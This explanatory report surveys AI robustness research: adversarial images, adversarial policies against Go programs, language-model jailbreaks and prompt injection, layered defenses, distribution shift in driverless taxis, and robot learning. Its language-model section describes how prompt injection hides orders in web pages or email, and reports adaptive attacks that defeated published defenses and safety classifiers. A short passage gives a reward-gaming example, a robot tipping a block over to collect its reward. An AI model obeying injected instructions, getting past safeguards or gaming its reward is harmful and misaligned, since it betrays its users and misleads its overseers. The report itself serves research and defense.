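*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributed adversarial examples to patterns in photographs that help to predict the label but that people cannot see and tiny changes can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using these patterns. In one experiment, the researchers made invisible changes to images until a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered image "cat" and trained a new network only on such images. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised ordinary photographs far more often than chance, so the changes must have contained something that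 real photographs of cats share. This also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks trained on similar photographs.

Critics have since narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's parameters. Because both kinds exist, a single explanation is unlikely to cover every attack.

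Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) were more pessimistic. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they proved that in a simple setting like the following, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust. Suppose one clue to an object's identity is right 95% of the time and hard to alter, while hundreds of others are weak and easy to alter but together are almost always right. The most accurate classifier adds up the weak clues, and an attacker can defeat it by shifting each of them slightly. A robust classifier has to rely on the hard-to-alter clue, so it is right only 95% of the time. This trade-off may be avoidable for photographs, since people recognise objects accurately without reacting to invisible changes.

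A newer theory is that small changes fool a network because it accepts far too many images as members of each category. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated that real photographs of any one category vary in only about 20 independent ways. The images that an ordinary network labelled "cat" with at least 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 ways, and many looked like random noise. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly every point, so a small change is enough to move a photograph of a dog into it.

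Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could cause both. Their result for CLIP, a model trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures, is more direct evidence about scale. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a cat" still had about 2,650 dimensions, so training on far more varied data had not removed the mismatch.

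### Robust accuracy since 2017

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. These are the figures for the most robust network on each of three collections of photographs:

| Photographs | Largest change allowed | Best ordinary network | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
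| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 images has risen from 46% with Mądry and colleagues' network to 75%. That is a large improvement, given that an ordinary network with 95% accuracy scored 0% under the same kind of attack in Salvatore and colleagues' tests. But the most robust network still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, and it makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary network. Part of this gap on unaltered images comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

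The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so the lack of recent progress may partly reflect a loss of interest. Scaling studies better indicate what more effort could achieve. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial photographs, then fitted a scaling law to the results. They then trained a network on 500 million images, guided by this law, and reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record. They also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets.

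The same law predicts that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their own best network needed. Predictions that far beyond the measurements are very uncertain, and a better training method would change them. But even with adversarial training and more data than most fields have, scale alone clearly brings only small gains in robustness for the computation it requires.

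### Whether people are fooled too

The scaling law levels off at about 90% accuracy, which is close to an estimate of human accuracy. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would have classified all the other images correctly, overall human accuracy would have been 90.5%. The attack had changed 727 of the images in a way that made the original label wrong, and for about two-fifths of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network.

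Without the 727 misleading pictures, the network would score 79.5% and the people 96.5%. Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap stays at about 17 points and those pictures do not explain it. The usual test is still partly unfair to the network, because the attack searched for weaknesses in the network and not in the people. A fair test would need an attacker who could calculate which pixels most affect a person's judgement.

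Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images that two robust networks labelled differently with high confidence. For example, one network chose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each of the four networks matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

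The first figure is weak evidence against the networks. When two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches any given person, so the average has to be 50%. However, none of the four did noticeably better than the rest, which is still informative. A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time on the same images. Adversarial training thus makes networks somewhat more like people, but a large difference remains.

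### Beating superhuman Go programs

Several possible explanations for why neural networks can be fooled do not apply to the board game Go. The best programs play far better than any person, the rules clearly determine the winner, and opponents are part of the game, so a program need not give up ordinary skill to become robust. One might therefore expect a program that plays well enough on average to be hard to exploit.

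In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they were poor at Go and human amateurs could easily beat them. Their strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

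KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the flaw. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third replaced the network with one of a different design. The two training defences protected against the original attack but did not remove the underlying weakness, even in a game as small and fully specified as Go. Newly trained opponents beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the same basic strategy.

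### Language models under attack

Attacks on language models have more serious consequences than lost games. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer prohibits, such as explain how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email, and a model reading it for a user follows the instruction. As in Jia and Liang's test, an outsider adds text to a passage. Current models are good at ignoring irrelevant facts, but an injected sentence gives an order, and the model has to recognise that the order did not come from its user.

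*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared several families of models on classification tasks such as detecting spam, and found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve but more computation. Attackers did steadily better as they used more computation. They had the advantage at every model size in the study, because doubling the computation used for defence less than doubled what an attacker needed. The trend suggested that defenders might gain the advantage if models became much larger, but nobody had reached that point.

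In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks in the study. As inference compute increased, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. The rate did not fall for some attacks, including requests where it was debatable whether the model should comply.

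Researchers have often overestimated defences by testing them against attackers who do not adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates close to zero. Researchers working on image models and on defences for KataGo had already found that defences which seem strong can fail against attackers who adapt.

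Developers now report some attack success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, especially strong prompt injections succeeded about 5% of the time on the first attempt, about a third of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within a hundred. The attacks succeeded more often against other leading models of the time.

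If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure implies that the model resisted reliably in some situations and was vulnerable in others. The card is a year old and may overstate the weakness of the newest models. It also describes determined attackers, whereas most web pages contain no hidden instructions. But an assistant with access to someone's email and bank account needs a much lower attack success rate, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people and needs it to work on only a few.

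### Layers of protection

Some developers think a robust network may be unnecessary. Companies guard against employees falling for fraudulent emails by requiring a second signature, limiting payments and watching for unusual activity. An AI system can have similar layers, such as filters on its inputs and outputs and a rule that a person must approve any large payment.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, described filters that check both the user's requests and the model's answers. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and within a week four participants had got past all eight levels of the challenge.

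Layered defenses are weaker than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a model and a filter each stop 95% of attacks independently, only one attack in 400 gets through both. But a program that can make 1,000 different attempts would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker looks for inputs that defeat both layers together. Limiting repeated attempts and banning accounts that make them therefore help, and approval rules can contain the damage from an attack that succeeds. But unlike a company's employees, every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works once can work everywhere until the developer fixes it.

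Vulnerability to adversarial examples persisted. Image networks still fail the original test by a wide margin, even after allowing for images that would also mislead people. Newly trained attackers have defeated the defended Go programs and most of the published defences for language models. Ordinary users seldom notice because few of them are attacked, but that could change if attackers targeted more of them. Models have nonetheless become considerably more robust. The gains on images came from adversarial training, which larger networks and more data made more effective. The gains in language models came mainly from safety training, longer reasoning and filters. Larger pretraining by itself contributed little measurable improvement.

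## Do models still fail when conditions differ from their training data?

Most failures in use happen without an attacker. A model that did well in testing can start making mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or a road closes for repairs. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift is far more common than adversarial examples but milder, because nobody has searched for the most damaging inputs and the model only needs to do well on average in the new conditions.

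### Photographs that should have been just as easy

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested a very small change in conditions. They built a new ImageNet test set by the original method, collecting photographs from Flickr and paying workers to check that each showed the right object. The new set had 10,000 photographs, ten for each category. Networks typically scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old one, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

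The networks kept almost the same ranking on the new test, and each extra point on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test, as some suspected, recent gains should have partly vanished on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the difficulty to noise in the workers' judgements, which had let in harder photographs than intended. Correcting for this noise cut the average drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6. The remaining drop may still reflect a real weakness in the networks, since trained people in a 2020 study by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues did equally well on both sets.

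Larger shifts from the training data did more harm. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, to the original test photographs at five strengths each. Networks had become much more accurate since 2012, but damage still lowered their accuracy by about as much. Training on damaged pictures did little to help with other kinds of damage. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks trained on one kind of visual noise could beat people at recognising objects through it, yet did very badly with another kind.

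ObjectNet, by Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019), changed the scene rather than the picture quality. Paid workers photographed objects in their homes, following instructions about the room, the camera angle and the object's orientation, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. This produced 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those, networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Many of the photographs contained several objects, so in 2020 Ali Borji cropped them to the object in question. This recovered part of the loss, but most of it remained.

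The Breakout result that Marcus cited against deep learning came from *Schema Networks* (2017), by Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious. They trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent to bounce a ball off a paddle and knock out bricks. When they raised the paddle slightly, its average score fell close to zero. Their alternative, which learned rules about how objects affect each other, kept playing well. It had an advantage, though, because it received a list of the objects and their positions, while the standard agent had only the pixels.

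A more varied training set could reduce this kind of failure. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a game that can generate as many levels as researchers want. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it was still noticeable after thousands, whereas a person who has played ten levels of such a game rarely has trouble with a new one.

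### Shortcuts

A network can score well in training by relying on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. An ordinary test set cannot reveal it, because the test examples come from the same source as the training data and contain the same clue.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on X-rays from a new source. They trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where only about 1% did. A network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. It could therefore improve its pneumonia predictions by recognising the source, without looking at the lungs. On a scale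 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana.

The best-known language case is HANS, a test that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. It concerns inference, where a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second must be true. In the usual training data, the answer tends to be yes when the two sentences share most of their words. HANS contains pairs for which that rule gives the wrong answer, such as:

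- The lawyer was sued by the baker.
- The lawyer sued the baker.

BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary test of whether one sentence implies another. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the first sentence did imply the second. When it did not, BERT was right less than 10% of the time in most categories, far worse than guessing. McCoy and colleagues later fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The ordinary scores all fell within about a point of each other, but scores on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66%. Networks that score almost the same on an ordinary test can therefore have learned quite different rules.

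Better pretraining improved results on HANS, and in 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues investigated why. They found that well-pretrained models learned more than other models from the few training examples that broke the word-overlap rule. When the researchers removed most of these examples, the pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining.

### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on ordinary photographs will usually also be more accurate on unusual ones, so a higher score on ObjectNet does not by itself show that a network copes better with shift. Rohan Taori and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by comparing 204 ImageNet networks on many shifted tests. For each test, they plotted the networks' shifted accuracy against their ordinary accuracy and fitted a curve, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the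 difference between the actual and the expected figure:

$$\rho = A_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Effective robustness is how far a network's accuracy on a shifted test exceeds what is typical for networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. If networks that get 80% on ImageNet typically get 68% on the shifted test, one that gets 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Most networks had almost none, including those trained to resist artificial image damage like that in ImageNet-C. The main exceptions were trained on larger and more varied data, and even their gains were small.

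OpenAI's CLIP produced much larger ones in 2021. Alec Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet to match each picture with its caption. It can then classify a photograph by checking whether "a photo of a banana" or "a photo of a lemon" fits better, with no training on ImageNet's labels. They compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional ImageNet network that had the same ordinary accuracy:

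| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet (Recht and colleagues) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| Photographs chosen because a similar network failed on them | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because CLIP and ResNet-101 have equal ordinary accuracy, β predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. If ResNet-101 lies on the curve, the last column shows CLIP's effective robustness. The bottom row exaggerates the difference because that test was built from photographs that a model closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified. But ObjectNet's photographs were not selected that way, and CLIP's accuracy was only about 4 points lower on them than on ImageNet, while ResNet-101's was nearly 44 points lower.

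Part of CLIP's advantage came from not having been trained on ImageNet's photographs. When Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet's training set, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Many of those 9.2 points must therefore have come from learning patterns specific to ImageNet.

### Had CLIP seen it all before?

CLIP differed from a conventional network in several ways at once, including the amount and variety of its training data and its use of captions. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (2022). For one comparison, they recovered the original captions of more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a model on the pairs using CLIP's method. Captions alone added little or no effective robustness, nor did the other features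 of the method, and the main cause of CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training images.

That leaves open what the variety did for CLIP. The overall accuracy of any model is

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where *q* is the share of inputs unlike anything in its training data, *a* is its accuracy on familiar inputs and *b* its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Suppose *a* is 95%, *b* is 40% and half the pictures in a test are unfamiliar. The model scores 67.5%. If broader training data brings the unfamiliar share down to a tenth, it scores 89.5%, even though it is no better at dealing with anything new. A test of sketches measured *b* for ResNet-101, which had trained on photographs. For CLIP it may mostly have measured *a*, because the internet is full of sketches.

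In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first released in 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted tests because its training data contains similar pictures. They took a public collection of captioned pictures and deleted those most similar to the test pictures, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than the ones in ImageNet's training set. Models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but were still much more robust than a conventional network, so near-duplicates did not explain CLIP's robustness.

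But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a violin leaves thousands of other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, sorted pictures by style and trained models on natural photographs alone. These models did far worse on sketches and paintings, and the researchers concluded that models trained on web-scale data had only seemed to cope with unfamiliar styles.

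The two results are compatible. CLIP generalises well within a style, so it does not need to have seen a particular sketch or one much like it, but it generalises much less well to styles missing from its training data. Larger and broader pretraining clearly improved *a* and reduced *q*. The evidence that it improved *b* is weaker, and most of it concerns pictures that differ only modestly from familiar ones.

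### Altered animals, tissue samples and new materials

The gap kept narrowing on the 2019 tests. In 2022 Google's CoCa, which was also trained on captioned and labelled pictures, scored 82.7% on ObjectNet and 86.3% on ImageNet without training specific to either. Researchers have had to test later models on things that rarely appear on the internet to find failures.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or a three-stripe Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The best models of early 2025 described the normal versions perfectly but averaged 17% on counting questions about the altered ones. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number, so a model would report four legs on a five-legged dog. The training data probably contained so many examples of four-legged dogs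 that the picture hardly affected the answer. Those models are now well out of date, and the leading ones seldom miss a question on Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, although most of their remaining mistakes there concern pictures.

In medicine, more data has not removed the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. WILDS, a 2021 collection of real-world data shifts by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, includes a task in which a network looks for tumours in microscope pictures of tissue. A standard network was right 93% of the time at the hospitals that had supplied its training pictures and 70% of the time at a new one. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the colours vary. In 2025, Edwin de Jong and colleagues examined ten much larger pathology models, pretrained on huge numbers of tissue pictures, and found that all ten strongly encoded which medical centre a picture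 came from. Only one encoded the tissue's biology more strongly than the centre, and then only slightly. A diagnostic tool built on one of these models could easily pick up the same shortcut, though this finding does not prove that the models misdiagnose patients.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025) comes closest to measuring *b* directly. Kangming Li and colleagues tested models on more than 700 tasks that involved predicting the properties of materials with a chemical element or crystal structure missing from the training data. They found that the models did well on most tasks, but that most of the "new" materials had features within the range the training data already covered. The models did poorly on materials outside that range, and more data or longer training helped little there and sometimes made the predictions worse.

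### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a demanding test of distribution shift in ordinary use because city streets keep producing situations that no engineer planned for. Waymo, the leading American operator, runs driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In October 2026 it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In California alone, passengers took a record of about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

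Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from an institute that American car insurers fund, compared the two in the same areas and years, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that someone would report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

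Waymo's advantage over human drivers differed by city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) lists crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the cars had driven too few miles there to support a firm conclusion.

These comparisons are inexact because people report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Misjudgments could make Waymo's advantage look smaller or larger than it is, but the error would have to be very large to account for a threefold difference.

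Waymo has published figures for a longer distance, about 271 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The company has an interest in the result, but its figures are consistent with the insurers' study.

Neither set of figures measures how the cars respond to unfamiliar conditions. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also chooses where to operate, tests in each city before opening and can suspend service in bad conditions. These restrictions are sensible, and they all lower *q*.

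### The power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, which put Waymo's whole fleet in an unfamiliar situation at once. Stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation from three days later. Waymo said the cars could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had got past more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up.

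In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs help once an hour and each request takes one minute to answer, 17 people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car need help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Staffing for an average day is far too low when the same unexpected event affects every car at once, and a crash rate averaged over years does not measure this weakness.

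Brooks and Waymo mostly agree about what happened but interpret it differently. Waymo described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days that it was now adjusting to the size of its fleet, and said it was giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks thought the requests looked like a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars. Removing the requests would fix the traffic jam but wouldn't show that the cars no longer needed the help.

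The figure of 7,000 dark signals supports Waymo's account. San Francisco has only about 1,300 intersections with traffic lights, so the figure must count individual crossings by its cars, which evidently managed most of them. It is unclear how many they managed without a person's confirmation, and knowing that would settle much of the argument.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies promised in 2018, because three groups of people support its cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car, for example, to ignore a missing green light or to turn left instead of right. For about $20 a time, gig workers go out to fix physical problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

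A closed door has little to do with machine learning, but the remote staff matter here because they supply judgement in exactly the situations that are unfamiliar to the software. Brooks has a stake in the comparison because he founded a company whose warehouse robots work without remote staff. Those robots also depend on people, though, since anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it. How often people have to help is a better measure than whether they help at all, and Brooks named the rate of human intervention as the key to whether driverless taxis will be profitable.

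### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger described a car that went through cones, swerved around trucks and drove away from the police. In June the company filed a recall report covering more than a dozen such incidents. It updated the software to better handle construction and emergency closures, and by the end of July its cars were returning to freeways in the San Francisco area (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

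On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective fix.

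Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company describing them as largely isolated. They may have been rare. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars passed correctly, and at 357,000 rides a week, something that happens once in a million rides will happen about every three weeks. But the recurrence counts against Waymo more than the number of incidents does, because the company had the examples from May and had updated its software to address the problem, and its cars still drove into the next closure.

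A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for a person to answer, but this also works less well on freeways. At 65 miles an hour the car travels 95 feet every second, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous, so the software has to handle the situation correctly the first time.

### Less novelty or better judgement?

Failure under distribution shift partly gave way, by the standard used throughout this report. Models now do well on most of the photographs that networks failed on in 2019, and the gap on ObjectNet has nearly closed. But they do not reliably pass newer tests that move them outside their training data, such as those with altered animals and unfamiliar materials. Driverless taxis are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but a type of road closure that any driver would recognise has forced them off the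 freeways twice in one year.

Larger and more varied pretraining was the main cause of the gains on photographs. For self-driving taxis, the gains came from driving data, engineering, careful choice of roads and human help. In both cases, most of the improvement came from reducing how often models encountered unfamiliar conditions. This is valuable, but the approach works less well in hospitals, because their equipment differs and relatively few images are available for training.

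Language models that reason at length are the strongest evidence that models can do much more than adjust to a small change, such as a raised paddle in Breakout. The leading ones have worked out the rules of small games that came without instructions by exploring and writing out their reasoning. They could try again after a failed attempt, whereas a self-driving car approaching a row of cones has only a few seconds to respond and cannot experiment.

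## Why has robotic manipulation improved more slowly?

Manipulation means grasping, moving and using objects. Unlike a driverless car, which has to avoid contact, a robot loading a dishwasher has to touch almost everything, and each touch changes the scene because plates tip and forks slide. Factory robots have done a narrow form of manipulation for decades. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The limitation researchers documented between 2015 and 2019 was in handling objects that vary in shape and position.

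### Picking contests, grasping and a Rubik's cube

From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots took household goods from warehouse shelves. The first winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of the twelve requested items in 20 minutes, using a suction cup attached to a vacuum cleaner. Nikolaus Correll and colleagues, who analysed the contest, found that the best robot handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. They estimated that a person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour with hardly any mistakes. The 2016 winner, from Delft, reached about 100 an hour but still failed roughly one time in six. In 2017 the organisers made preparation harder by showing teams half of the items less than an hour before the run.

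Google tried to improve grasping by training robots on large numbers of attempts. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues had up to 14 robot arms make 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, and trained a network to predict from the camera image whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. About one grasp in five still failed on new objects. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 580,000 attempts, and the arms succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects they had not practised with. So by 2018 robots could already pick up an unfamiliar object from a bin, but they could not do much with it afterwards.

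OpenAI attempted a much harder task, turning the faces of a Rubik's cube with one human-like hand. An ordinary program worked out the moves, so the network only had to carry them out. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the best network would solve a cube needing 15 face rotations 60% of the time, and one needing 26, the hardest case, 20% of the time. Both figures come from ten attempts. For these tests, the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and zero.

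The network had practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. OpenAI could not simulate the cube accurately, so it varied the simulation. Training began in a single simulated world, and whenever the network did well, the program widened the range of one property, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube. By the end, the ranges were so broad that the real cube was one more variation. This worked far better than choosing the ranges by hand, which never produced even half a solution.

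But the results were fragile. When the researchers reran an older network that turned a plain block, its average fell from 18.8 successful turns in a row to 4.0, presumably because they had since changed the hand and the simulator. The cube-turning network kept working despite a rubber glove or a poke from a toy giraffe, but the researchers did not measure how much such disturbances reduced its performance.

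### The trouble with trial and error

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) explained why so few robots learned through reinforcement learning. Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, believed the method could eventually work but told people who asked that it probably wouldn't solve their problem.

One reason was the amount of practice that reinforcement learning required. The best method of the time needed about 18 million frames to reach human level on a typical Atari game. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play for a game that most people pick up in minutes. This hardly matters when a computer can play thousands of games at once, but a robot arm has to practice in real time and wears out.

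Designing rewards was another problem. Researchers in one study wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face. The robot tipped the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only a finished stack would remove this loophole, but a robot that starts with random movements may never finish one, and so may never get a reward to learn from.

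Even with a good reward, training could fail. Irpan trained a network ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Three of the runs failed. With a real robot, each run might take weeks.

### From a picture to a motor command

Most robots that learn today start by copying people. Someone operates the robot by remote control, often hundreds of times for one task, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A network then learns to produce the movement the person made in each situation. This avoids the reward problem and the long period of random movement.

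The networks are usually vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web and training it further on such recordings. RT-2, which Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a simple example. Told to pick up a banana, it works as follows:

1. A camera takes a picture. One part of the network converts it into a series of number lists, which the model processes in the same way as word fragments.
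2. The model reads these together with the instruction. Attention heads link the word "banana" to the part of the picture that shows one.
3. The model writes out eight numbers as if they were text. One says whether the task is finished, three how far to move the hand, three how to rotate it and one how far to open the gripper.
4. Ordinary software converts those numbers into distances and angles, and then into commands for the motor in each joint.
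5. The camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats, one to three times a second in the largest version.

Each movement number is a whole number *k* from 0 to 255, which stands for a position within a fixed range:

$$x = x_{\min} + \frac{k + 0.5}{256}\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, then *k* = 192 means a move of about 2.5 centimetres to the right. Because the commands are tokens, training can use the same loss as for text, with the recorded movement taking the place of the next word.

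A few commands a second is too slow for folding a shirt, so the company Physical Intelligence added a second network to its π0 model in 2024. This network refines random numbers into a sequence of 50 smooth movements, so the robot can move continuously while the larger network prepares the next sequence. Other designs add planning. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a robot that, when asked to sort laundry by colour, writes out that white clothes go in the white bin and then plans to pick up the red sweater before moving.

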